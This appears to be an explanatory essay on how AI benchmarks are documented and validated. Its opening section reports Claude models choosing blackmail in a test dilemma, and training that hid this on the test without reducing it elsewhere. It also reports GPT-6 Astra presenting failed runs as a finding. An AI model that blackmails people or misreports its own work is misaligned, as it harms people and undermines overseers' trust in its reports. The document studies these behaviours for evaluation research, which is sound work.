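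Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly in 22% of cases. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on examples in which it resisted the temptation. They also tried training it on examples in which a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice.

| Further training | Amount of text | Misconduct on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
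| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

On this test, the last two methods look equally good. But Anthropic also runs automated audits for many kinds of misconduct in other situations. Training on similar dilemmas did not improve audit results, while the model trained on advice did better than the others on the audits' overall measure of misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on cases like the test is risky, because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer elsewhere. They report the same pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar dilemmas. It hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test,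 but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

GenBench's categories describe the difference between the two results fairly well:

| | Similar dilemmas, then the test | Similar dilemmas, then the audits | Advice, then the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | None (close to i.i.d.) | Cross-domain or robustness | Cross-task |
| Shift type | None | Covariate | Covariate |
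| Shift source | None | Fully generated | Fully generated |
| Shift locus | None | Finetune train–test | Finetune train–test |

The first column has no marks because the researchers generated the training cases to resemble the test. The low misconduct rate in that column is therefore comparable to BERT's good score on a random split of MNLI, and the audits are comparable to HANS. In the other columns the shift is covariate because the situations change while the standard of good conduct, set out in what Anthropic calls Claude's constitution, stays the same. The researchers know there is a shift because they made the training data themselves, but they judged how different the data was and didn't measure it.

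The type row fits less well. Going from giving advice to acting alone is a change of task, but an audit can also include new subjects and temptations. "Robustness" suits the idea that the model learned something too narrow, but Kutasov and colleagues trace the original misconduct to gaps in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, rather than to an accidental pattern in it.

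A more basic difficulty is that the six types all describe abilities. When Claude chose blackmail in this test, its written reasoning sometimes acknowledged that the plan could count as blackmail, so it could evidently recognise the problem. The test measures what a model does when it could either blackmail or refrain, and a card would need a new box for this, perhaps "conduct". The motivation row comes closer to covering conduct, because the description of its fairness category includes a wish for "responsible" models, though the examples concern bias and the treatment of different groups.

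Another experiment doesn't fit the locus row at all. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories was about blackmail, but with a large enough collection the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The text resembles pretraining data, but the model trains on it after pretraining and before it learns from conversations. The researchers then put several versions of a smaller model through reinforcement learning, and the benefit of the documents lasted. To describe this on a card, researchers would need to name each stage and say which ones they compared.

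### Is nearly everything close to i.i.d.?

Hupkes and colleagues mention, without taking a side, the provocative view that nearly all uses of the largest models are close to i.i.d. If that were true, none of this would matter much for those models.

The objection is plausible for common requests, such as rewriting an email or explaining a standard piece of code. It is weaker for languages with little text, and the argument as Hupkes and colleagues state it covers only English. Even if a huge collection contains an example of nearly everything, test data is i.i.d. with it only if both contain things in the same proportions. BERT learned the word-overlap shortcut even though some pairs in MNLI contradict it, because far more pairs supported it. Similarly, the software tasks in MaxxBench closely resemble tasks that developers use widely, yet small changes to them lowered two strong models' scores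 by 13 to 16 points.

For a closed model, "close to i.i.d." is as much an assumption as "assumed shift". An author could support it with the methods above, for example by showing that scores stay about as high on rewritten questions and on questions from after the cut-off. The card has no box for the result, so anyone who holds this view must use the text to give the explanation that Hupkes and colleagues ask for.

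A further problem for the objection is that some models have several training stages, and a request can be close to the data from one stage and far from the data from another. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude treated the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it like the stories in its pretraining data, many of which are science fiction about AIs that behave badly. As evidence, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in one of the scenarios had a name other than Claude. If they are right, Claude misbehaved because the scenario was familiar from pretraining. Anthropic wanted the model to follow its much smaller safety training instead, but the scenario was out-of-distribution for that data.

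## Does a benchmark measure what its name says?

Researchers can know exactly what a model was trained on and still be wrong about what their test measures. When they label a test "compositional" or "robustness", readers will take its score as a measure of that ability. Psychologists call such an ability a construct, because testers can't observe it directly and have to infer it from behaviour. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it does.

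### Evidence for a construct

The idea comes from psychological tests of traits such as personality. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, treat construct validity as an umbrella for several kinds of evidence. Suppose a licensing office used a written quiz on traffic rules to measure driving ability:

| Kind of evidence | Question | The quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Does the test cover every important part of the ability? | It leaves out steering and parking |
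| Convergent validity | Do scores agree with other tests of the same ability? | People who do well should also do well on a road test |
| Discriminant validity | Do scores differ from those on tests of other abilities? | The quiz fails if it mainly ranks people by how well they read |
| Predictive validity | Do scores predict later performance? | People with high scores should have fewer accidents |
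| Ecological validity | Does the test resemble real use? | Answering questions at a desk is unlike driving in traffic |

SCAN's "jump" test looks like a test of recombining familiar words, so it has what psychologists would call face validity. The other evidence for its validity is weaker, because compositional tests often rank models differently, and changes that raised networks' SCAN scores did little to improve their German-to-English translation.

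*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels of measurement: a loose background concept, a precise version of it, an instrument such as a benchmark, and the individual measurements. Wallach and colleagues write that machine learning researchers tend to jump from the loose concept straight to the instrument. The GenBench taxonomy fills part of this gap, because Hupkes and colleagues define each type of generalisation in words. But a mark on a card only links a definition to a test, without giving evidence that the test fits the definition.

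Readers can check the source and locus rows against a paper's description of its data, but not the type row, which depends on why models succeed or fail. Hupkes and colleagues also classify tests by what the researchers wanted to investigate, so a mark can correctly record that aim even if the test doesn't achieve it.

HANS has better evidence behind it than most tests. McCoy and colleagues' follow-up experiments support the claim that BERT relied on the word-overlap shortcut. "Robustness" is a much wider claim, because a model that passes HANS may still rely on another shortcut.

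Robustness may not be one ability. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. It adds up ratings of five signs that needn't go together. If robustness is like this, two good robustness tests can disagree, and neither measures robustness as a whole.

### A bias test that resembles a reasoning test

Desai and colleagues also tested whether individual benchmarks are mislabelled. One of them, BBQ, tests for social bias with questions about ambiguous situations. For example, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the question can't be answered. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly.

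To test whether BBQ accuracy measures bias, one study ranked models by it and calculated the ranking's average correlation, ignoring sign, with rankings from reasoning benchmarks and from other bias benchmarks. The average was 0.15 higher for reasoning (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because developers of commercial models often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias.

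Another benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, was closer to knowledge than to bias. It asks models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, given a list of attributes, then compares the predictions across race and gender. A model that knows more about real inequality may show larger gaps between groups and so score worse. OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, did fit its label, as it was much closer to the other over-refusal benchmarks than to any of the capability benchmarks.

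The BBQ result is good evidence that BBQ accuracy measures something different from other bias benchmarks, but weaker evidence that it measures reasoning. Bias benchmarks correlate poorly with each other, so BBQ can easily correlate better with another group of benchmarks. Desai and colleagues also did not control for general ability, which might raise scores on both BBQ and reasoning tests.

### Benchmarks of general ability

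*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) criticises benchmarks that researchers present as measures of general abilities such as "language understanding" or "visual understanding". The title comes from a *Sesame Street* storybook in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum's rooms are arbitrary, including one that holds only carrots, and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

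Raji and colleagues see the same arbitrariness in GLUE. Its creators collected 30 proposals from colleagues and dropped many for practical reasons, such as licences or awkward formats, and no theory of language determined the choice. Half of the tasks Raji and colleagues count are inference tasks, all are in English, and none covers pragmatics, the study of what people mean beyond their literal words. They also complain that GLUE neglects negation, though its diagnostic set covered it.

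The other main example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its creators took the categories from an English dictionary database built for another purpose. In the 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India.

Raji and colleagues argue that such labels encourage inflated claims. In 2021, when Microsoft's DeBERTa model beat the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and colleagues also repeat Kiri Wagstaff's warning about average scores. An accuracy of 80% may be good enough for classifying irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat, so the average of the scores on two such tasks has no clear meaning.

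The museum comparison is weaker than it seems, because a finite test can represent something much larger, as an opinion poll does. The stronger argument is that pollsters know which population they are sampling from, but nobody has listed the tasks that make up language understanding, so GLUE's tasks could not be sampled the same way. Adding more tasks doesn't solve that problem.

Raji and colleagues recommend benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks, like the early ones for speech recognition and machine translation. To study broader abilities, they suggest other methods, including analysing errors and building sets of examples that each test a known difficulty. HANS is close to what they ask for, as long as readers don't treat it as a measure of language understanding.

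### What 445 benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark papers justify their labels. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and NLP conferences. Searching for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. They used GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522, which 29 experts then read, keeping 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

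For each benchmark, a reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about the phenomenon the benchmark should measure, the task, the scoring and the claims. A second reviewer sorted the answers into standard categories, and the first reviewer checked the result.

| What the papers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Used only artificial tasks | 28.5% |
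| Scored at least partly by exact match | 81.3% |
| Reported uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar phenomena | 35.2% |

Of the papers' definitions of what they measured, 47.8% were contested, meaning that researchers disagree about them or that no clear definition exists. Only about 41% of the papers gave a widely accepted definition.

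Two people independently reviewed 46 of the papers to check the coding. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.524, where 1 is perfect, which is only moderate. On a yes-or-no question, this means they gave the same answer about 76% of the time. The percentages also describe what authors wrote about validity. A benchmark can be valid even if its paper never argues that it is, and the argument in a paper can be poor. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference.

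Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark developers should define the phenomenon they want to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, and choose questions that represent the whole task. If they reuse data, they should explain what they changed and why. They should also prepare for contamination, report uncertainty, study the models' errors, and explain why the test measures what they say it does.

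Sampling matters when a benchmark reuses exam questions. AIME, an American mathematics contest, uses numbers chosen to be easy to handle without a calculator. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't measure how well it handles large, awkward numbers, which are difficult for language models.

Bean and colleagues apply their advice to GSM8K. Its creators clearly describe the phenomenon they want to test and wrote new problems, but they attribute the difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues would measure how much each contributes. They would also let models answer with a mathematical expression for the scoring program to calculate, so that arithmetic errors don't lower a score for reasoning. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics but ask for more clarity when people use it to test logical reasoning.

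### Three claims from one score

Whether GSM8K is a valid test depends on the claim its scores are used to support. This dependence on the claim is the central idea of *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), which quotes the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

Their framework starts with the claim someone wants to make. The claim may concern something directly measurable, called a criterion, or something that can only be measured indirectly, called a construct. If the test measures something other than what the claim is about, the claim needs either evidence that the score predicts that thing or a well-supported theory that connects the two through some underlying ability. The further the claim goes beyond the measurement, the more evidence it needs.

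Salaudeen and colleagues apply this to GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Companies have presented it as a test of graduate-level reasoning. The evidence in the table comes only from the paper that introduced GPQA:

| Claim about a model with a high score | Evidence needed | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| It can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these subjects | The questions cover the subjects, and the result holds for other question sets | Experts wrote the questions and outscore non-experts, but some topics may be missing and there is no comparison with similar tests |
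| It can answer scientific questions in general | Also, GPQA scores predict results on other science exams | Expert scores provide a standard, but there is no comparison with real graduate exams |
| It can reason in general | Also, scores agree with other reasoning tests and don't just reflect knowledge | There is no comparison with other reasoning tests, and memorised knowledge could explain a high score |

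GPQA tried to separate expertise from looking things up by giving people without the relevant expertise access to Google. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that these people also had limited time, which makes the comparison with a model harder to interpret. The claim that GPQA measures general reasoning has since become harder to defend, because Desai and colleagues found that reasoning benchmarks and knowledge benchmarks rank models in much the same way.

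Broader claims about generalisation need more evidence. A SCAN score is nearly all the evidence needed to claim that a network can interpret SCAN commands containing a verb it has only seen alone. Claiming that the network will also cope with new word combinations in French requires a test like the one Chaabouni and colleagues ran. Claiming that it generalises compositionally requires agreement across many tests, which researchers have mostly failed to find. An evaluation card has the same box for all three claims.

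Salaudeen and colleagues also consider what happens when people act on a claim. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act includes benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk. A misleading benchmark name could therefore lead regulators to impose too many or too few obligations on a developer.

### Top of an index, below the standard at work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, publishes an index that summarises models' results on many benchmarks. The organisation also gives models tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. People grade the models' work against a list of requirements that an employee would have to meet, and the score is the share met.

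In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, each met 65% of the requirements. They were also nearly level on the index, at 166 and 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including newer ones from both companies. None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

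A high place on the index is therefore weak evidence that a model can do this work without someone correcting it. Epoch tested too few models to estimate how well the index predicts performance at work. The index may still be a good summary of benchmark results and separate weak models from strong ones. One number can also hide a model's strengths. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of the index but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

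The hand-graded score has weaknesses too. It covers one organisation's work, and a model can earn many of its points by meeting easy requirements. Hong and colleagues also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it well enough, so the average leaves out something AI can already do. But the tasks are real and graded by the standard Epoch applies to people, so the claim "this model can do Epoch's work" goes only slightly beyond what the score measures.

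Hong and colleagues explain that a score of 65% is still a failure because someone would have had to reject or revise every piece of work. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported the empty runs as a key finding about the models.

Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmarks differ from real work. Benchmark developers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and they often aim to distinguish new models from old ones rather than from people. Companies also sometimes train models for the benchmarks.

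### Prediction without a construct

Many people who use benchmarks don't care about constructs. They want to choose a model, and a test can help them even if nobody agrees on what it measures. According to Raji and colleagues, the first benchmarks in computing were standard programs that buyers in the 1960s and 1970s ran on different computers to decide which one to buy.

Salaudeen and colleagues take this defence seriously, drawing on Lissitz and Samuelsen (2007), who argued that the evidence a test needs depends on its use. If a model's accuracy on Olympiad problems reliably predicts its accuracy on textbook linear algebra, people can use the first to predict the second without settling what "mathematical reasoning" is. There is some evidence that benchmarks work this way. Salaudeen and colleagues cite research showing that training methods and network designs which improve results on several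 benchmarks also tend to help on new tasks. Liu, Lee and colleagues also found that the question-answering benchmarks they compared ranked models similarly, although the benchmarks' creators meant to test different abilities.

The defence is good, but it needs a different kind of evidence. Someone has to compare benchmark scores with the results that matter, as Epoch did, and keep doing so, because a relationship that held for last year's models can fail once developers start training for the benchmark. Without some idea of why the scores predicted those results, nobody can tell in advance when this will happen.

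Defending a benchmark by showing that its scores predict another useful score works only for some uses. A team choosing a hate speech detector needs evidence that detectors with better test scores do better on its own website, but doesn't need "robustness" to be a single ability. Lake and Baroni, however, built SCAN to find out whether networks combine words systematically, as people do. If SCAN doesn't measure that, a high correlation with some other useful score won't answer their question.

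## What do other forms of evaluation documentation record?

A benchmark's name and a score aren't enough to judge whether it suits a particular purpose, so several groups have designed standard forms for the missing information. Three of these forms have nearly the same name. The GenBench card, from 2022, describes the generalisation experiments in one paper. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposed a short summary of a single model's test results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presented a public website that brings together published results for thousands of models. It came from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from universities and companies. The example forms for a fourth format, Eval Factsheets, also have the heading "Evaluation Card".

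The GenBench card follows the pattern of two older forms. Model cards, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, summarise what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Datasheets, by Gebru and colleagues, are questionnaires about where a dataset came from, what it contains and how people should use it. Dhar and colleagues criticise such forms for treating evaluation as one topic among many, taking a long time to write and often ending up where few readers look.

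### Describing a benchmark

*BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Piorkowski and colleagues, 2024) presents a template with 30 fields for a benchmark's creators to fill in. The fields cover the benchmark's goal, intended users, data, scoring and limitations, and legal matters such as licences and consent. The creators also list unsuitable uses and similar benchmarks.

Sokol and colleagues give example cards for BBQ, which tests social bias in question answering, and RealToxicityPrompts, which measures how often a model continues text in a toxic way. Both benchmarks concern harm to social groups, so the choice between them isn't obvious from their names. A social media company that wants to reduce offensive output could see from the cards that RealToxicityPrompts suits it better, because BBQ doesn't test open-ended writing.

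The cards are less useful for judging whether a benchmark measures what its creators intended. The BBQ card states that the benchmark's goal is to measure social biases and that higher accuracy means better performance. Desai and colleagues later found that BBQ accuracy agrees better with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, which a reader couldn't learn from the card. The template has a field for the names of similar benchmarks but none for how well their results agree.

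Filling in 30 fields takes time, so *Auto-BenchmarkCard* (Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025) automates the work. The program collects a benchmark's research paper, its page on Hugging Face (a platform for sharing models and data) and its entry in a catalogue of benchmarks. A language model drafts the card from this material. The program then breaks the draft into short factual statements, finds the source passages relevant to each one and scores how well they support it. A score near 1 means the sources clearly support the statement, near 0 that they contradict it, and around 0.5 that they don't settle the matter. A language model or a person then corrects the statements with low scores.

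*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) is a questionnaire designed for any evaluation, including those in which people or other models judge the answers. Its 27 questions, some of them optional, fall under five headings: who made the evaluation and when, what it evaluates, what data it uses, how it works, and how reliable it is.

Their factsheet for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, includes useful warnings that the prompt format changes scores by 10% and that the test cases are public, which makes contamination possible. The factsheet for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, is less accurate. It gives the size as 80 questions but describes the design as a continuous arena with periodic updates, which better fits Chatbot Arena, a benchmark the factsheet lists separately as similar. If the questionnaire's designers can make this kind of mistake, others probably will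 too.

### Describing a model's results

Dhar and colleagues want developers to write an EvalCard when they release a model, and to put the card wherever people download or use the model. The card lists the languages and kinds of input that the developers tested, followed by a table of abilities and a table of safety features. Each row names a benchmark and its scoring rule, then gives the zero-shot score and, in a separate column, scores with other prompts. The zero-shot score is meant to give readers a common basis for comparing models.

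The example card, for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, shows how hard it is to get that common basis. Only three of the nine rows on abilities have a zero-shot score. The model scored 85.1 on GSM8K with eight worked examples in the prompt, and 32.5 on MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems, with four. Readers can at least see from the card which scores aren't comparable. Dhar and colleagues built it from published information, and they had trouble finding consistent details for all three models they tried.

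The ability column gives each benchmark a single word or short phrase, such as "Math" for GSM8K. This label is clear to a non-expert, but it omits the questions Bean and colleagues raised about how much GSM8K also tests reading comprehension.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a machine-readable format for evaluation results. Each record covers one evaluation run and has sections for the source of the result, the model, the settings and the scores. It can also link to a file with the model's answer to every question. Anyone can contribute records, and conversion programs turn the logs of common testing software into this format. In May 2026, the shared database had more than 200,000 results.

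The settings matter because the same model can get very different scores on what looks like the same test. Reported MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B include both 63.7 and 48.8 because they came from different testing software. The database keeps both results, each with its own details.

Sometimes two scores aren't comparable because they were calculated differently. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 on a standard collection of Wikipedia text when the calculation averages over tokens and 8.79 when it averages over words, even though the model's predictions are the same. Someone who compared one model's per-token figure with another model's per-word figure could easily pick the worse model.

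Batzner and colleagues also reran 14 benchmarks on three models and compared the answers one by one with published records. On one reasoning test, the published answers from a Pythia model were empty and scored zero, but the same model produced real answers on the researchers' own computers. An average score would have made this look like a lack of ability. The format helped them find the discrepancy, though it can't always show the cause.

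### Joining the records

The Evaluation Cards website combines the last two kinds of information. According to EvalEval's *Data sources & structure*, the website takes descriptions of benchmarks from Auto-BenchmarkCard and results from Every Eval Ever, rather than running tests itself. Programs match up the different names people use for the same model or benchmark.

Reuel and colleagues place each score in a hierarchy with five levels. Their example is the statement that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH:

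| Level | In the example |
|---|---|
| Family of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite that combines several benchmarks | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | MATH-500 |
| Split | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | Accuracy |

"Split" here means a part of a benchmark, not the division into training and test data. This level would have helped readers of the HANS results, because BERT's low accuracy on the pairs where the shortcut fails would have appeared in the hierarchy separately from the overall score.

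The website also computes four signals that warn readers about gaps:

| Signal | What the website checks |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the result comes with the main settings needed to run the test again |
| Completeness | How many of 28 fields about the benchmark and its results contain information |
| Provenance | Whether the model's developer or someone else reported the result, and what risks the benchmark concerns |
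| Comparability | Whether scores for the same model and test differ by more than 5% between setups or organisations |

For ordinary tests, the reproducibility signal checks only the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum answer length. For tests of agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, it also checks for the plan and the limits on the run. The default view shows the warnings in plain language, and researchers can switch to a view that lists the missing settings.

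Reuel and colleagues based the project on interviews with technical evaluators, engineers and policy staff, and on a review of 52 papers about evaluation practice, from which they took 730 recommendations. They left out recommendations about steps that evaluators rarely publish, such as trial runs, because having to supply new information would discourage people from taking part.

### Does any form record the kind of generalisation?

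The fields of each format show what its designers thought readers would need:

| Form | Each record describes | Who fills it in | Ability measured | Contamination | How test and training data differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBench card | The experiments in a paper | The paper's authors | Type of generalisation | No field | Shift type, source and locus |
| BenchmarkCards and Auto-BenchmarkCard | A benchmark | Its creators, or a program | Goal and tasks | No field | No field |
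| Eval Factsheets | An evaluation | Its creators | Principles tested | Under known limitations | No field |
| EvalCards | A model | Its developers | One label per benchmark | No field | No field |
| Every Eval Ever | A run of an evaluation | Contributors, often with a conversion program | Free-text description only | No field | No field |
| Evaluation Cards | Results, with details of the benchmark | Programs | Goal and tasks | Free-text limitations only | No field |

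Of these forms of documentation, only the GenBench card has a field for the kind of generalisation that a test examines. Among the others, Eval Factsheets comes closest. It lists 14 properties of a model that an evaluation can assess. One is robustness, which Bordes and colleagues define to include stable performance when the distribution of the data shifts. The Evaluation Cards website also has a robustness label. But a robustness label would not distinguish HANS from the hate speech splits by Züfle and colleagues, and it might not distinguish either from a test that only adds typos to familiar questions.

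Forms that describe benchmarks leave this gap because how far a test differs from training data depends on the model as well as the test. HANS would have the same BenchmarkCard whether researchers used it on BERT or on GPT-4o, although the difference from the training data is known for BERT and unknown for GPT-4o. Contamination also depends on the model. The HumanEval factsheet can include a warning that public test cases make contamination possible, but one model may recite nearly all the problems and another very few.

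Bordes and colleagues recommend combining a model card for the model, a datasheet for the training data and a factsheet for each test. A reader with all three would still have to compare the training data with the test. The GenBench card records the result of that comparison, but it leaves out too much else to replace the other documents.

GenBench's categories could most easily be added to formats that describe a particular model's results. Every Eval Ever already has a free field for extra details where contributors could enter the five marks, though other researchers couldn't count on finding them there. Adding a permanent field would be harder. Batzner and colleagues included a field only if someone already reported the information, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and they expected others to be able to report it in future. The type of generalisation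 might meet these conditions, but the shift type would have trouble meeting the last one whenever the model is closed.

Reuel and colleagues call a structured field for contamination their most important near-term extension. The field would record how evaluators checked for contamination and who has access to the test questions.

### What the 2026 audit found

Reuel and colleagues used their website to measure how well people document evaluations. On 4 June 2026, it held results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Their paper's main text reports 101,955 results and 12 interviews, while the abstract reports 101,843 and 10, a difference too small to affect the findings.

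| Finding | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of model, benchmark and metric without at least one setting needed to rerun the test | 96.5% | 50,461 |
| Benchmark documentation fields with information (median) | 10.7% | 28 fields, for 635 benchmarks |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% | 49,865 |
| Comparisons between organisations in which scores differ by more than 5% | 51.9% | 181 |

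The first figure is striking because the signal requires only two settings, and even a result with both might be impossible to reproduce without the exact prompt. However, a setting may be missing from the database because the conversion program never found it, even if the evaluators published it elsewhere, such as in their code.

The median of 10.7%, or three fields out of 28, depends heavily on how many benchmarks have a card from Auto-BenchmarkCard, so it doesn't show how well creators document their benchmarks. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a card. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a card were 93% complete and the rest were 11% complete. The median benchmark is therefore one without a card. If the program produced similar cards for about 110 more benchmarks, just over half would have one and the median would rise sharply, even though their creators would have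 published nothing new.

Benchmark creators have often published more than one would infer from the figure, since most of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed defined what the benchmark was meant to measure.

Almost all pairs have results from only one party, which is more worrying because scores often disagree when someone repeats a test. On the website, for example, the company Artificial Analysis gives the model QwQ-32B a score of 76.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but its score on a Hugging Face leaderboard is 12.0%. However, the 51.9% comes from only 181 comparisons. Reuel and colleagues also use the same 5% threshold for every test, and two runs on a small benchmark can differ by that much by chance.

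Dhar and colleagues argue that developers should write the evaluation summary because they know the model best, but developers don't necessarily publish what they know. Reuel and colleagues found 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both the developer and an outside party had reported results. The outside parties gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers gave none.

A benchmark can be well documented even when the results reported on it are not. For MMLU-Pro, 26 of the 28 documentation fields contain information, but 98% of the 5,079 reported results lack at least one setting. Reuel and colleagues decided against grades and pass marks partly because they worry that developers will present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation.

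By November 2026, EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards* website had grown to 134,652 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and 78% of them lacked at least one item about the setup, down from 96.5% in the paper. Better reporting may explain only part of this drop, or none of it, because the website now describes the signal differently and includes more sources.

### Should people or programs fill in the forms?

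People tend to leave the most useful parts of voluntary forms blank. Hofmann and colleagues cite a large analysis of model cards by Hugging Face, which found that authors often described the model and its training but left out evaluation, limitations and risks. They also cite a 2025 study by Rao and colleagues, in which only 14% of model cards mentioned risks, and 96% of those used identical text. A copied card is arguably worse than a blank one, because it looks as if someone considered the model's risks.

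The Evaluation Cards website has a field where volunteers can record whether a model or benchmark is still in use. In June 2026, this field was empty for every benchmark. The website was new, so this is weak evidence that volunteers won't fill it in, but few authors outside the GenBench project seem to have used the GenBench card either.

Programs can save people the effort of writing documentation. *CardGen*, a 2024 system by Liu and colleagues, writes model and data cards from repositories and papers, and *MetaGAI* (2026) cites it as evidence that automatic generation can make documentation more complete. But a program can only extract what somebody has published, and it can pick the wrong part. Hofmann and colleagues describe a benchmark that is mainly in English and Spanish but has some questions in Portuguese. A card that lists Portuguese as the benchmark's language would pass their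 factual check because the source mentions Portuguese, and the check wouldn't detect that the card omits English and Spanish.

Sokol and colleagues combined the two approaches by having GPT-4o mini draft cards for 100 benchmarks and then asking the benchmarks' authors to check them. Of the 25 who replied, 10 said everything was correct or needed only minor clarification. Others corrected dataset sizes, links and descriptions of the method, and some said the risks listed in the draft didn't apply to their benchmark. Most liked the format. Correcting a draft is much less work than filling in a blank form, but drafts with this many mistakes would be risky to publish unless the authors check them.

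This approach might also work for GenBench cards. A program could often find the shift source and locus in a paper, because authors usually describe where their data came from and how they trained the model. Motivation would be harder, since even the GenBench team had to infer it. The shift type would be hardest. If a paper didn't compare the test data with the training data, the right mark would be "assumed". Defaulting to "covariate" because most published studies use it would hide the missing comparison that "assumed" was meant to show.

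### Do readers choose differently?

The evidence that documentation helps readers is mostly readers' opinions. Sokol and colleagues interviewed ten people who had evaluated models, six of them PhD students. They asked how the participants chose benchmarks and what made this difficult, then showed them an example card. A strong majority said that such cards would help them. More than half asked for sample questions and direct comparisons with similar benchmarks, which suggests that the card alone wasn't enough for them to choose a benchmark.

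Reuel and colleagues also report positive reactions. One policy specialist described the time the website saves as "huge". They plan to study how people use the website in practice.

Neither study measured whether a card led anyone to choose a different benchmark or model, or whether the choice was better. People who agree to be interviewed about a new tool are also likely to be polite about it. A better test would give some participants cards and others only the original papers, ask both groups to choose a benchmark for the same purpose, and have experts judge the choices without knowing who had seen the cards.

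### What official guidance asks evaluators to report

Governments have begun to write reporting guidance too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on 30 January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft's recommendations are voluntary and have three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST accepted comments until 31 March.

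*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) built on the draft in July, and still linked to the draft version. It was published by NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, for outside organisations that test models with existing benchmarks. Before testing, these organisations should define exactly what they want to measure, and document whether each benchmark measures it directly, is only related to it, or predicts some real outcome. This requires more than filling in the ability column of an EvalCard, because evaluators must also judge how accurate the benchmark's own description is.

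The network also wants evaluators to record the model version, the company hosting the model, the prompts and the settings, and to keep full logs. It wants them to report uncertainty and any output in which a model comments that it is being tested. If evaluators routinely did this, far fewer results would lack the settings that Reuel and colleagues looked for.

One recommendation applies held-out data to prompts. Evaluators often try many prompts, and if they choose the one that does best on the questions used for the final score, that score will be too high. NAAIMES suggests using a few questions for first experiments, usually 70–80% of the benchmark for improving the prompt, and the remaining 20–30% for the final result. If the questions are divided at random, this is an i.i.d. test of the prompt, which shows whether it works on other questions from the same benchmark, but not whether it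 works on different kinds of questions.

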